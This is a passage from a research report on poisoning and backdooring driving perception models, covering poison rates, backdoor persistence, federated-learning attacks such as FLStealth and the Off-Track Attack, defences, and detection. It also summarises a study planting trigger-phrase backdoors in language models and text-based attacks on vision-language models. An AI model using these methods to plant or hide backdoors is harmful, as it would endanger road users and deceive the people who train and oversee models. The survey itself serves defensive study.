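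The CHAI attacks were run-time attacks on systems that decide where to go. That CHAI could also produce false training labels is an inference, which the DriveLM result only partly supports. DriveLM still recognised the pedestrians and changed only its decision, so a similar model might put correct boxes around them. The risk is greater if a company uses such a model to label what the car should have done.

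CHAI's test on CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, is closer to object labelling. The drone was searching for a police car and mistook a civilian car with the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on it for one. The attack succeeded in 95.5% of tests on CloudTrack. A vision-language model also matches objects to descriptions when it labels or selects driving images, so a van with the word "AMBULANCE" on its side could plausibly get the wrong label in the same way. A command such as "Turn left" would probably have no effect on YOLO-World, which compares parts of the image with class names and does not follow instructions.

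Text could also influence which clips a company keeps. In the Mcity engine, three of the five detectors had to agree for a frame to be selected. An attacker would have to mislead at least three detectors to get a frame selected, but could get one discarded by misleading just enough of them to leave fewer than three in agreement.

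## How much poisoned data is needed and how long its effect lasts

The attacks described so far altered anything from 16 lidar frames to almost a third of the training images. Most of the datasets held a few thousand images, while a fleet operator may train on millions. A larger fleet dilutes the poisoned data, which protects against attacks that need a fixed share of the training set but not against those that need a fixed number of examples. It also gives the attacker more places to insert poisoned examples.

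### The amounts that researchers used

Most researchers tested only one poison rate, so their results don't show whether a lower rate would also have worked. A few varied the amount. Han and colleagues poisoned between 20 and 100 images in the version of their lane attack that uses false labels. Twenty images had most of the effect of 100. With the cones in view, the predicted direction of travel was off by 16 to 25 degrees with 20 images, depending on the network, and by 21 to 25 degrees with 100.

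The trigger in *CIS-BA* (2025) was a relation between two objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. On the YOLOv3 detector, the attack success rate rose with the poison rate up to 0.9% and then levelled off.

| Study | Task | Poisoned samples | Poison rate | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsons and Li | Lidar detection | 16 of 3,260 | 0.5% | 73% of people reported as cars |
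| Han and colleagues, false labels | Lane detection | 20 of 3,626 | 0.55% | Direction off by 16–25° |
| *CIS-BA* | Camera detection | Not given | 0.9% | Success levels off |
| Zhang, Tian and colleagues | Segmentation | At most 500 | 5% | 88% of car pixels classified as road |
| Patel and colleagues | Traffic lights | About 3,000 of 37,000 | 8% | 77% accuracy at the poisoned lights |
| Liao and colleagues, motorways | Lane detection | About 360 of 3,600 | 10% | 89–97% of lanes missed |
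| Liao and colleagues, mostly city streets | Lane detection | About 8,800 of 88,000 | 10% | 66–82% of lanes missed |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Lidar detection | About 560 of 3,712 | 15% | Attack success rate of 90–94% |

The last column mixes different measures, so the rows don't form a ranking. Han's 20 images are the best evidence that a small number of poisoned images can be enough, because unpoisoned networks shown the same cones were off by only 0.8 to 3.1 degrees. The lidar result with 16 frames has no such control. Han's attacker could, however, falsify the labels, and the cones were pasted into image files.

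Every poison rate in the table is at least 0.5%. In a dataset of a million images, 0.5% would be 5,000 images, while Han's 20 images would be 0.002%. For a fleet, the 5,000 figure applies if the share of poisoned images matters, and the 20 figure applies if the count does.

### Whether the share or the count matters

The largest test of this question used language models and was run mostly by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

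They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase. They judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down.

With 250 documents, the rise was more than 200 for all four model sizes, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The two smaller models gave similar results when trained on half or twice the usual amount of text, so the finding doesn't depend on training data increasing with model size.

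Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

However, 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor in a language model that operates software tools, and counted it as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Successful backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. This also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the experiment was a much weaker test of dilution.

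#### Why the finding might carry over to perception

A plausible explanation is that clean examples do little to counteract a backdoor. A million images of ordinary stop signs may weaken the yellow-square backdoor only slightly more than ten thousand would.

The training schedule also matters, because language models mostly read their training text once, while engineers usually train perception models on the same images many times. Suppose a dataset contains 50 poisoned images and the engineers train for 20 passes. The network then processes poisoned images 1,000 times in total, whether the dataset holds 10,000 images or a million. But if the engineers stop after processing 200,000 images, a network trained on the larger dataset processes poisoned images only about ten times. Exposure therefore depends on the number of poisoned images when the number of passes is fixed, and on their share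 of the dataset when the total number of images processed is fixed. This is arithmetic, not an experimental result, but it suggests that how much poisoned data an attack on a fleet needs depends partly on how the company sets its training budget.

The comparison is also open to doubt. A trigger phrase is the same string of characters every time, while a sticker looks different with every change of distance, angle and light, so a network may need more examples to learn it. Large fleets may also record correctly labelled stop signs that happen to have yellow squares on them. Each of those images would weaken the backdoor, and the company would collect more of them as its dataset grows. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more poison.

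#### What the vision experiments add

Liao and colleagues used a 10% poison rate on two lane datasets of very different sizes. Their attack that makes lanes disappear removed 89–97% of lanes on the smaller dataset, TuSimple, but only 66–82% on the larger one, CULane, even though they poisoned about 24 times as many images there. Neither the poison rate nor the number of poisoned images predicts this difference. Liao and colleagues attribute it to CULane's more varied scenes. TuSimple shows motorways, CULane shows busy urban scenes with pedestrians and junctions, and a fleet dataset is more varied than either.

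The image-classification experiments in *Checkerboard* used 20 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 small photographs and also 20 in a set of 162,770 faces, which fits the idea of a fixed count. But they used 520 for ImageNet-100, a set of 129,395 larger photographs in 100 classes. Those 520 images made up 40% of the class that the attacker wanted the model to report, compared with 0.04% for the faces. The researchers chose these counts and did not measure the minimum needed, but the ImageNet-100 figures show that a tiny share of a dataset can be a large share of one class.

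None of these studies directly tested dilution by adding a fixed number of poisoned driving images to increasingly large sets of clean ones. Until a study does, a fleet operator has no good reason to rely on dilution. The figure of 250 also doesn't transfer to video clips.

### What happens to the poison rate over several rounds

A data engine retrains its model again and again, so the poison rate changes even after the attacker stops. Let p(t) be the poison rate in round t. For the next round, the engineers keep a random share r of the old set and replace the rest with new data whose poison rate is q. Then

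p(t+1) = r·p(t) + (1 − r)·q.

After t rounds, this gives

p(t) = q + rᵗ·(p(0) − q).

The old poison shrinks by the factor r each time, and the overall poison rate approaches q, the rate in the new data. If q is 0.1%, the overall rate ends up near 0.1% however much old data the engineers keep, as long as they replace some of it.

Now take the 50 mislabelled stop signs among 10,000 images, and suppose that the attacker has stopped, so q = 0. With r = 0.5, the poison rate halves in every round. The same equation also describes a company that deletes nothing and doubles its dataset with clean images each time, because old data again make up half of the next set. The number of poisoned images is very different in the two cases:

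| Round | Poison rate | Poisoned images if the set stays at 10,000 | Poisoned images if the set doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 25 | 50 of 20,000 |
| 2 | 0.125% | 12 or 13 | 50 of 40,000 |
| 3 | 0.063% | About 6 | 50 of 80,000 |

If a backdoor's strength depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data, the backdoor in the last column may be as strong in round 3 as it was at the start, even though the poisoned share has fallen by seven eighths. A company that reports a falling poison rate may therefore have reduced the risk very little.

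The assumption that engineers keep old images at random is also doubtful. Companies prefer to keep rare and difficult scenes, and a sign with a strange sticker may count as one. The poisoned images would then stay in the dataset longer than the equation predicts.

The share says even less if the engineers continue from the previous model's weights. Those weights may already contain the backdoor, and they can still contain it when p has fallen to zero. What happens next depends on the training method:

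- **Training from scratch** discards the old weights. A backdoor can return only through the data, so it disappears if the engineers find and remove every poisoned clip, and the new model learns it again if they don't.
- **Fine-tuning on new data alone** leaves the poisoned clips behind but keeps the weights. The backdoor lasts until further training overwrites it.
- **Fine-tuning with replay** mixes stored examples from earlier rounds into the new data. The backdoor can survive in the weights, and any poisoned examples in the store refresh it.

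Starting from a clean model does not protect against new poison. Parsons and Li fine-tuned a fully trained, unpoisoned detector and added the 16 poisoned frames during that single round.

### Forgetting and backdoors that resist it

A network that trains only on new data gets worse at what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The field of continual learning tries to prevent this. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) describes replay as one of the field's main approaches. Another is regularisation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Both aim to preserve what the network has learned, and neither method distinguishes a backdoor from useful knowledge.

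*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) tested how long backdoors last. In one experiment, the researchers split the CIFAR-10 photographs into five tasks of two classes each, trained a network on the tasks in sequence and poisoned only the first. They tried three existing attacks, one of them clean-label. With a regularisation method called Learning without Forgetting, the attacks' success fell as the network learned more tasks.

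Guo and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors don't persist. Their figures suggest a more gradual decline, since the three attacks still averaged a 73–75% success rate over the five tasks. In an illustration using a single picture of a dog, the clean-label attack stopped working at the second task and the other two at the third and fourth.

Forgetting was probably faster in the experiment than it would be in a fleet. Each new task brought two new classes, such as ships after dogs, while a car's perception model detects much the same classes after every update. Smaller changes in the data should change the weights less, giving a backdoor a better chance of surviving.

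Guo and colleagues then designed two backdoors to last. For one, the attacker controls the training of a single task and ties the backdoor to the neurons that matter most to that task. After four more tasks, the weights of these neurons had changed by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. When the researchers tied the backdoor to random neurons instead, it failed from the second task onwards.

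In most tests, this backdoor succeeded about 90% of the time across the tasks, and its lowest success rate was 82%. It also worked in 82–86% of cases on photographs of real objects next to an orange ball, which was the trigger. For the other backdoor, the attacker changes the training code, and this change affects every task.

A person with a sticker can't do either of these things, and a labelling contractor probably can't either. The supplier of a pre-trained model could, because it controls the whole first stage of training. The experiments are therefore better evidence about downloaded weights than about poisoned fleet data.

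Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that came only from poisoned data. They resumed the training of a half-trained language model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training. Every mixture had produced a backdoor with a success rate of nearly 100%, but one backdoor faded faster than another at first and was still the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A high success rate just after training therefore gives little indication of how long a backdoor will last.

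Replay gives attackers another target, because the store of old examples is small and engineers use it repeatedly. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) attacked such a store in a system that detects hostile network traffic. Falsifying labels at random causes damage that is easy to notice. A backdoor in the same store left overall accuracy almost unchanged, and its effect showed up only in tests on traffic containing the trigger. Results may differ for road images, but an attacker with the same access could keep poisoned data in a fleet's training set long after the original clips were gone.

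### Poison spread thinly over many rounds

An attacker who worries about detection could add a few examples in every round. If n poisoned images enter each time and the engineers keep a share r of the old ones, the number in the dataset approaches

n / (1 − r).

With ten new images per round and r = 0.5, the total never exceeds 20. With r = 0.9, it passes 50 in the seventh round and approaches 100. If the company never deletes anything, the total grows without limit. An attack that needs 50 images could therefore fail against one company and succeed against another that receives the same ten per round. No study has tested this slow version of the attack on a perception model.

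Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, tested something more elaborate. Their attacker wants general damage instead of a backdoor, and wants it to arrive too suddenly for anyone to stop the training. The attack relies on how a single training step changes a model's errors. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the next batch of images, the direction in which the weights would increase the error on that batch fastest. Training moves the weights a small distance β the opposite way. If v is the same kind of gradient for a set of test images, the error on the test images changes by roughly

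−β·(v·g).

Normally v and g point in similar directions, so v·g is positive and learning from the batch also reduces the test error. The attacker slightly alters many earlier batches so that v·g becomes strongly negative for one particular later batch. Learning from that batch then makes the model worse at everything else. Each altered batch must also keep the model's current accuracy normal to avoid suspicion.

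Pang and colleagues trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 20,000 steps, then on altered images for 1,000 steps, so that altered images made up about 4.8% of all the images it processed. Accuracy stayed within its usual range, at 82.09%, but one further step on an unaltered batch reduced it to 27.66%. Without this preparation, a single poisoned batch lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

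This percentage greatly understates the access the attacker needs. They adjust each batch to the model's current weights, alter every image in it and know which batch comes last. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) also stresses that this interaction with the training process distinguishes the attack from ordinary poisoning. Periodic retraining in a data centre removes most of this control, because the engineers shuffle the data and an outsider sees the model only after its release. The release tests would also catch a model with 28% accuracy. The danger is greater for a model that updates itself continuously without a test between updates.

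*Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) considers a weaker attacker who controls a few sensors in a larger system and wants a backdoor to survive the system's updates. This attacker is closer to someone who has hacked a few cars, but can still monitor the model's loss on every training sample, which someone outside the company normally couldn't do.

### When a poisoned model helps to make its own training data

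The recurrence treats q as something the attacker controls. In a data engine that uses automatic labelling, q could also depend on the model. Suppose that the labelling model has a backdoor and that a share u of new clips happens to contain the trigger. The model mislabels a share a of these, and reviewers correct a share c of the errors. Then

q = u·a·(1 − c),

and false labels keep entering the training set after the attacker has left.

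If u is 0.1%, a is 80% and reviewers correct half of the errors, q is 0.04%. A company that adds 5,000 new images per round then gets two false labels per round, and with r = 0.5 the total settles at about four. The backdoor would probably fade, and a would fall too. With 500,000 new images per round, the same rates give 200 false labels per round and a stable total of about 400. If the backdoor's survival depends on the number of false labels, the loop could sustain itself in a large fleet but die out in a small one. This is conjecture, and it requires the trigger to keep appearing on the road, as a common object or a permanent sticker might.

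The way clips are selected for retraining could either preserve or weaken a backdoor. A strong backdoor makes a model confident about its wrong answer, so a method that picks uncertain images would skip the clips with the trigger. That keeps false labels out of the next training set, but also excludes correctly labelled examples that could weaken the backdoor. If the car brakes hard or a human takes over, the system may save the clip anyway, and an annotator may then label it correctly. No published experiment has tested this full cycle of selection, labelling and retraining on a driving model.

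The closest tests are in Guo and colleagues' study. Existing backdoors faded under Learning without Forgetting, even though it uses the old model's predictions as part of the labels for the next task. They also faded under a method that replays artificial images from a generator trained on earlier tasks. But the attacker had poisoned only the first task, so the new images contained no trigger for the old model to mislabel. The tests suggest that a model's ordinary predictions do little to pass on a backdoor, but they don't cover a fleet that keeps driving past the trigger sticker.

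#### Poisoned point clouds and data augmentation

Data augmentation, which creates extra training examples from existing ones, can similarly carry poison into the next dataset. Some earlier studies of images had suggested that it instead filters poison out, because artificial examples reproduce a dataset's common features and leave out the rare, altered ones. Lazrag and colleagues tested this on 3D shapes in a study presented in July 2026.

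Researchers trained a classifier on 1,500 shapes from each of two classes, after poisoning up to 40% of one class by randomly deleting half the points from each affected shape. They also trained a generative network on the partly poisoned class and gave a second classifier the network's artificial shapes instead. They tested both classifiers on the same 600 clean shapes.

| Poisoned share of the class | Extra misses without augmentation | Extra misses with augmentation |
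|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

The percentages understate the damage because Lazrag and colleagues divide the additional misses by all 600 test shapes, when only the 300 shapes of the poisoned class could be missed. The 17.6% therefore means that the classifier missed an additional 35% or so of that class.

Augmentation clearly made this attack more damaging, probably because the generator learned from damaged and intact shapes together, so any of its output could inherit some of the damage. Without augmentation, 60% of the class remained untouched. The experiment's design may also have exaggerated the effect, because the poisoned class consisted of artificial shapes while the other class consisted of real ones. As the generator's output got worse, real test shapes may have looked more like the other class.

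Lazrag and colleagues did not test a backdoor, and other kinds of augmentation could affect one differently. Lidar developers often paste labelled objects from one scene into others to get more examples, and each pasted copy of a car with the trigger would add a poisoned example. Randomly cropping camera images might instead remove the trigger from some of them.

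## Poisoned updates when vehicles train the model themselves

In federated learning, cars send model updates to a server instead of recordings, so the company loses most of its chances to notice poisoned data. Someone who controls a car can also send any update they like, instead of altering a scene or a label and hoping that training picks it up. The server sends every participating car the current weights, which Pang and colleagues' accumulative attack needed and which outsiders rarely have when training is centralized.

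### One round of training

At the start of a round, the server picks some of the cars and sends them the current model, θ. Each car k trains it for a few passes on its own n_k images and returns the change in the weights, Δ_k. The server then computes

θ_new = θ + Σ (n_k / N)·Δ_k,

where N is the total number of images. A car with more images therefore counts for more. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

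Suppose five cars train a model on 100 images each, and their changes to one weight are averaged. Four honest cars send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. If the fifth sends −9, the average is (4.0 − 9) / 5 = −1, so one car has reversed the direction of the update. That car needs only a rough estimate of the honest changes, which it can get by first training honestly. Adding more honest cars doesn't prevent this. Against 999 cars that each send 1.0, a single car can produce an average of −1 by sending −1,999.

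The attacker can also lie about n_k, the number of images its car reports. If the fifth car claims 600 images, its share of the average rises to 60%, and an inconspicuous update of −1 makes the average negative: 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. For this reason, *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) gives every car the same weight.

### Averages that resist outliers

A server can replace the average with a rule that a few extreme values can't move far. The median of the five changes (−9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1) is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.97. Both rules treat each weight separately, while Krum compares whole updates. It adds up the distances from each update to its neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the smallest totals.

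All of these rules fail if too many cars are hostile. Krum's guarantee holds only if fewer than (n − 2)/2 of the n cars are hostile, according to *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020). In a round with ten cars, that allows at most three hostile ones.

### FLStealth and the Off-Track Attack

Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested two attacks on a model that uses a camera image to predict a car's path as 17 points along the road ahead. The model predicts numbers instead of choosing a class (regression), so the attacker has no class labels to swap. The images came from the Zenseact Open Dataset, recorded in 14 European countries, and the correct paths came automatically from the recording car's position data.

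The researchers simulated 40 cars, four of them hostile. In each of 30 rounds, the server picked ten cars at random, and every car trained on 60 new images. About 30% of rounds would have no hostile car, and about 4% would have three or four.

FLStealth aims to ruin the model without looking suspicious. The hostile car first trains a model honestly, with weights θ_H. It then trains a second one, θ_B, to minimise

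−κ·(prediction error of θ_B) + (mean squared difference between θ_B and θ_H).

The first term rewards bad predictions and the second keeps the weights close to honest ones. The constant κ sets the balance.

The Off-Track Attack plants a backdoor. Malicious cars add a red square at a random position in 30% of their images and bend the last five points of the path to the right. The model didn't learn the trigger when too few images were altered, but altering too many made the update easy to spot.

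The table gives the model's error on test images. The last column is the additional error when the test images contain the red square.

| Defence | How it works | Error, no attack | Error, FLStealth | Extra error with the Off-Track trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain average | 3.11 | 342 billion | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops two updates at each end | 3.16 | 3.3 million | Not tested |
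| PCA Defence | Drops updates unlike the rest | 3.26 | 2.2 billion | 0.21 |
| FLTrust | Compares updates with one trained by the server | 3.04 | 484 | 0.39 |
| LFR | Drops cars that most worsen the averaged model | 3.06 | 42.5 | 0.39 |
| Krum | Keeps one central update | 3.56 | 5.42 | Not tested |
| Multi-Krum | Averages six central updates | 3.46 | 4.69 | 0.06 |
| Loss Defence | Tests each car's model separately, drops the worst four | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.19 |
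| LossFusion | Keeps the better result of LFR and Loss Defence | 2.99 | 3.09 | 0.20 |

FLStealth caused very large errors under most of the defences that compare updates with each other, as its design would suggest. Each figure is an average over ten runs, so a few runs with extreme errors may account for the largest averages. The trimmed mean also drops only two updates at each end, so it can't remove three hostile updates on the same side. Most runs of 30 rounds would include at least one round with three or more hostile cars.

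Loss Defence completely stopped the FLStealth attack because it measures prediction error, which the attack increases. LFR also measures error, but only after averaging the updates. Garg and colleagues noticed that two poisoned updates sometimes partly cancelled each other out. Removing just one then made the model worse, so LFR kept both and discarded updates from honest cars instead.

A model with an error in the millions would fail any release test, so FLStealth would mainly waste a company's time. The result under Krum is more worrying because the error rose by only about half, which a company might attribute to bad data.

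The backdoor results are harder to interpret. Garg and colleagues conclude that the Off-Track Attack evaded every defence, yet they also call Loss Defence and LossFusion effective against it. The extra error is small everywhere, partly because it is averaged over 17 points when the attack alters only five of them. They don't report how much the red square disturbs an unpoisoned model, so some of the 0.33 may not come from poisoning.

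The best evidence for the backdoor is visual. Models trained with Multi-Krum still predicted a turn when the square appeared, even though the extra error was only 0.06. In a photograph of a road in Singapore, a person held up the square on a computer screen, and a model trained with LossFusion predicted a path to the right, against the intended direction. With the person edited out, the predicted path was reasonable. This shows that the backdoor can work on images from outside the dataset, but not how often it does.

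Defences that measure error miss a backdoor because the model still predicts well on ordinary images, and those that measure similarity miss it because 70% of the attacking car's data is clean. A single accepted poisoned update is enough to make every car start the next round from a poisoned model, though later training on clean data may weaken the backdoor, as it did in the experiments on forgetting.

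### Honest cars that look hostile

Garg and colleagues assigned images to the cars at random, so every honest car had a similar mixture. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Real cars drive in different places, so their updates differ.

Suppose a weight helps the model recognise signs covered in snow. Four cars in Arizona send changes of −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, and one car in Norway sends 2.0. The average is 0.4, but the median is 0, so a server that uses the median ignores the only car that has recorded snow. The median does not distinguish this car's update from the hostile car's in the earlier example. This is a serious problem for a fleet because rare scenes are the main reason for collecting its data.

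*Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (2026) simulated 20 cars, each holding one 20-second clip from the Waymo Open Dataset. The clips, each recorded in one of six US cities, differed in weather, light and the objects they showed.

Differences between honest cars also make a hostile car's update harder to detect, as *ProDiGy* (2025) points out. If honest changes range from −0.1 to 2.0, a hostile change of 1.5 is not an outlier. A server can instead limit the size of every update, which keeps the Norwegian car's contribution but makes it smaller. One version, centred clipping, limits how far each update may lie from a central reference point. However, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that centred clipping can fail when the cars' data differ strongly and many updates are outliers.

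### What later driving studies found

Liu and Papadimitratos tested the standard rules on cars with unequal data. Their model classifies the road surface from camera images, and the hostile cars relabelled pictures of roads covered in water as dry. Thirty of the 100 simulated cars were hostile, and 20 took part in each round. These are the results for one of the six networks, DenseNet-121:

| Rule | Water recognised | Water classified as dry | Overall accuracy |
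|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 78% | 5% | 86% |
| Plain average | 30% | 41% | 79% |
| Median | 26% | 32% | 79% |
| Trimmed mean | 26% | 38% | 79% |
| Krum | 28% | 28% | 66% |
| FedTrident | 75% | 6% | 85% |

Models trained with the three standard rules recognised water even less often than those trained with the plain average. Another network, EfficientNet-B1, classified 69% of water images as dry with Krum and 33% with no defence. Krum keeps only one car's update, so if it picks a hostile one, no honest updates offset it. Unequal data also helped the attackers directly. With a plain average, the attack succeeded 19% of the time when all cars had similar data and 33% when they didn't.

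FedTrident, the defence proposed by Liu and Papadimitratos, uses only the last layer of the network, which has one output neuron for each class. Relabelling water as dry mostly changes the weights leading to the neurons for those two classes. The server finds the two neurons whose updates are largest and differ most from car to car, then sorts the cars into two groups by the weights leading to those neurons. It discards the more tightly packed group, because hostile cars share a goal and their updates therefore resemble each other more than those of honest cars do.

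The server also rates each car and excludes it when its rating reaches zero. It then subtracts the car's past contributions from the model, but this only approximately removes their effect because other cars have since trained on a model that included them.

The results are impressive but specific to this attack. On average, the defended system recognised the attacked class better than an unattacked system did (81% against 76%), so something besides removing the poison must have helped. An attacker could also try to avoid forming a tight group. *Poster* (2026), on federated models that predict how a traffic scene will develop, considers hostile cars that split one harmful change into several harmless-looking updates.

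The ratings would also fail to exclude a car that mixes enough honest updates with its hostile ones. A car starts at 0.80, gains 0.05 for an accepted update and loses 0.15 for a rejected one, or more if several are rejected in a row. Three rejections in a row exclude it. If it sends three honest updates for every hostile one, it regains what it loses and never reaches zero. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes this kind of on-off attack. The server would still discard each hostile update that it recognised.

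Other recent work leaves the question of backdoors largely open. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained driving behaviour, not perception. Against one attack, its defence avoided collisions in 100% of cases, while two older defences did so in less than 15%. *StratFL* (2026) offers a defence against covertly altered updates but leaves backdoors and poisoned data to future work.

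All these experiments assume that a large share of the cars is hostile. In a fleet of a million, 10% would be 100,000 cars. An attacker could probably control that many only by exploiting a flaw the cars share or by registering fake ones. If 100 cars were hostile and the server chose 1,000 cars per round, about one round in ten would include a hostile car. If the server also limited the size of each update, that car could move the average only slightly.

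None of these rules helps much when the street itself has been altered. If every car that passes a junction films the same misleading billboard, the cars send genuine updates that agree with each other. Labels that vehicles generate themselves could add to the problem. AI Sweden's *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data* reports promising results with such labels, but a car that misreads an altered sign would train on its own mistake, with no reviewer to correct it.

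### Privacy against inspection

FedTrident and every defence in Garg's table require the server to examine individual updates. But an update can reveal something about the recordings it was computed from. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) tested attacks that infer whether a particular record was in a participant's training data, and using a median or trimmed mean to combine updates did not reliably prevent them. In a car's training data, such a record might show where the owner was.

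Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. Suppose car A wants to send 1.0 and car B wants to send −9. They agree on a secret random number, say 37, which A adds and B subtracts. The server receives 38 and −46, and the sum is −8, the same as without the masks. The server can update the model with this sum but can't tell what either car sent, so it can't compute a median or find the poisoned −9. It can still test the new model on its own data, which would expose FLStealth but probably not a backdoor.

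One compromise is to let the server see sums of updates over small groups of cars. If nine cars are arranged in a 3 × 3 grid and the server receives one sum for each row and column, a single hostile car makes the sums for its row and column look abnormal, and the server can identify the car where they cross. With two hostile cars in different rows and columns, there are four suspects. Smaller groups make hostile cars easier to find but reveal more about each honest car.

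Liu and Papadimitratos instead let the server see every update in full, but have each car sign its updates with a temporary pseudonym. The server can link a car's updates within one training process, which the ratings require, but not across processes. An authority can trace a pseudonym to the car if necessary. The pseudonyms hide who sent an update but not what it contains, so a recording that identifies its owner could still reveal who sent it.

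### How far companies use federated learning

No public account names a carmaker whose customers' cars train a production perception model in this way. *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes the clearest production case, an NVIDIA platform that had been running for more than a year and had trained a dozen driving models, including one that detects traffic lights, signs and crosswalks. About 30 data scientists were using it. But its two participants are data-centre training systems, not cars. NVIDIA uses federated learning because privacy laws restrict moving recordings between countries.

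In this arrangement, staff at each site can inspect the local recordings, so poisoned clips have to get past the same checks as in central training. But the server takes an update from only one site at a time, so it can't use aggregation rules such as the median or Krum, which compare updates from several sites. If engineers found a backdoor in the shared model, they might also be unable to pool the recordings to trace its source.

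Another NVIDIA page, *Industry Use Cases*, claims that carmakers and research teams use federated learning across vehicle fleets. It names banks and drug companies that use the method, but no carmaker. Solooki, whose employer sells federated learning systems, writes in *From Pilot to Production* that most transport projects are still pilots. *Always Evolving* (2026) reviewed 61 studies of federated and reinforcement learning on industrial embedded systems and found that only 18% involved deployment on hardware.

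Several Swedish projects are trying to get further. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning*, which ran until March 2026 with Volvo Cars and the driving-software company Zenseact, aimed to find out what computing power and storage future cars would need to train models on board. The research institute RISE coordinates a separate project with Zenseact and NVIDIA, which runs until June 2027 and is still evaluating the method, according to Vinnova's *DART2* (2026). Carmakers still collect recordings centrally. Since April 2026, BMW has been able to gather image data from suitably equipped new customer cars in Germany, according to MarkLines' *BMW to use real-world image data to improve driver assistance systems* (2026).

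## Why poisoned data and backdoored models are hard to detect

Companies judge a new perception model mainly by its accuracy on test images. Such tests reveal damage that affects ordinary scenes, but a backdoor causes errors only when its trigger is present, and few test images contain it. Researchers have therefore developed methods that look for other evidence, such as unusual training samples or a pattern that flips the model's output. These methods often work against the attacks they were designed for, but they are less reliable on fleet data because companies deliberately collect unusual samples from their fleets.

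### Why a good test score proves little

Suppose one road image in a million happens to show a stop sign with a yellow square, the trigger from the first section. A test set of 100,000 images then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such image. If the model gets that image wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.001 percentage points, which is too small to prompt an investigation.

A poisoned model can score higher than a clean one in testing. If engineers set aside a tenth of their data for testing, about five of the 50 stop signs falsely labelled "speed limit" end up in the test set. A backdoored model scores higher on these because it matches all five false labels, while a clean model is marked wrong for recognising the stop signs.

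In experiments, clean and backdoored models usually score too similarly to tell apart. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in image classifiers that scored 92–93% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the same as a clean classifier.

Searching a simulator for dangerous situations may do little to reveal a backdoor. *BADControl* planted backdoors in the software that controls a car's speed and steering, not in its perception. In an adaptive cruise control test, the backdoor crashed the car every time, but a leading search tool found only one crash. Such tools vary the traffic and would produce the attacker's trigger only by chance.

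### Outlier tests on learned features

Poisoned images may look ordinary and still stand out in the features that the network computes from them. A trigger that reliably predicts a label is useful to the classifier, so training tends to amplify its effect on these features. Tran and colleagues use this to find the poison:

1. Train a classifier on all the data, including any poisoned images.
2. For each label, collect the features R(x) of every image x with that label and calculate their average, R̄.
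3. Find the direction v in which these features vary the most.
4. Give each image the score τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄)·v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores from every class and train again from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the engineers expect.

Suppose that 95 clean images have the value 0 along v and five poisoned ones have the value 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean image scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25.

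Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. In most tests, their method removed all or nearly all of the mislabelled images. In one of the worst tests, 57 of the 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a clean classifier. The method did not work on raw pixels, which vary too much for the poison to stand out.

The method's mathematical guarantee requires the poisoned images to be far enough from the clean ones. If ε is the poisoned share of the class, σ² limits how much each group varies in any direction and d is the distance between their averages, the condition is

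d² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

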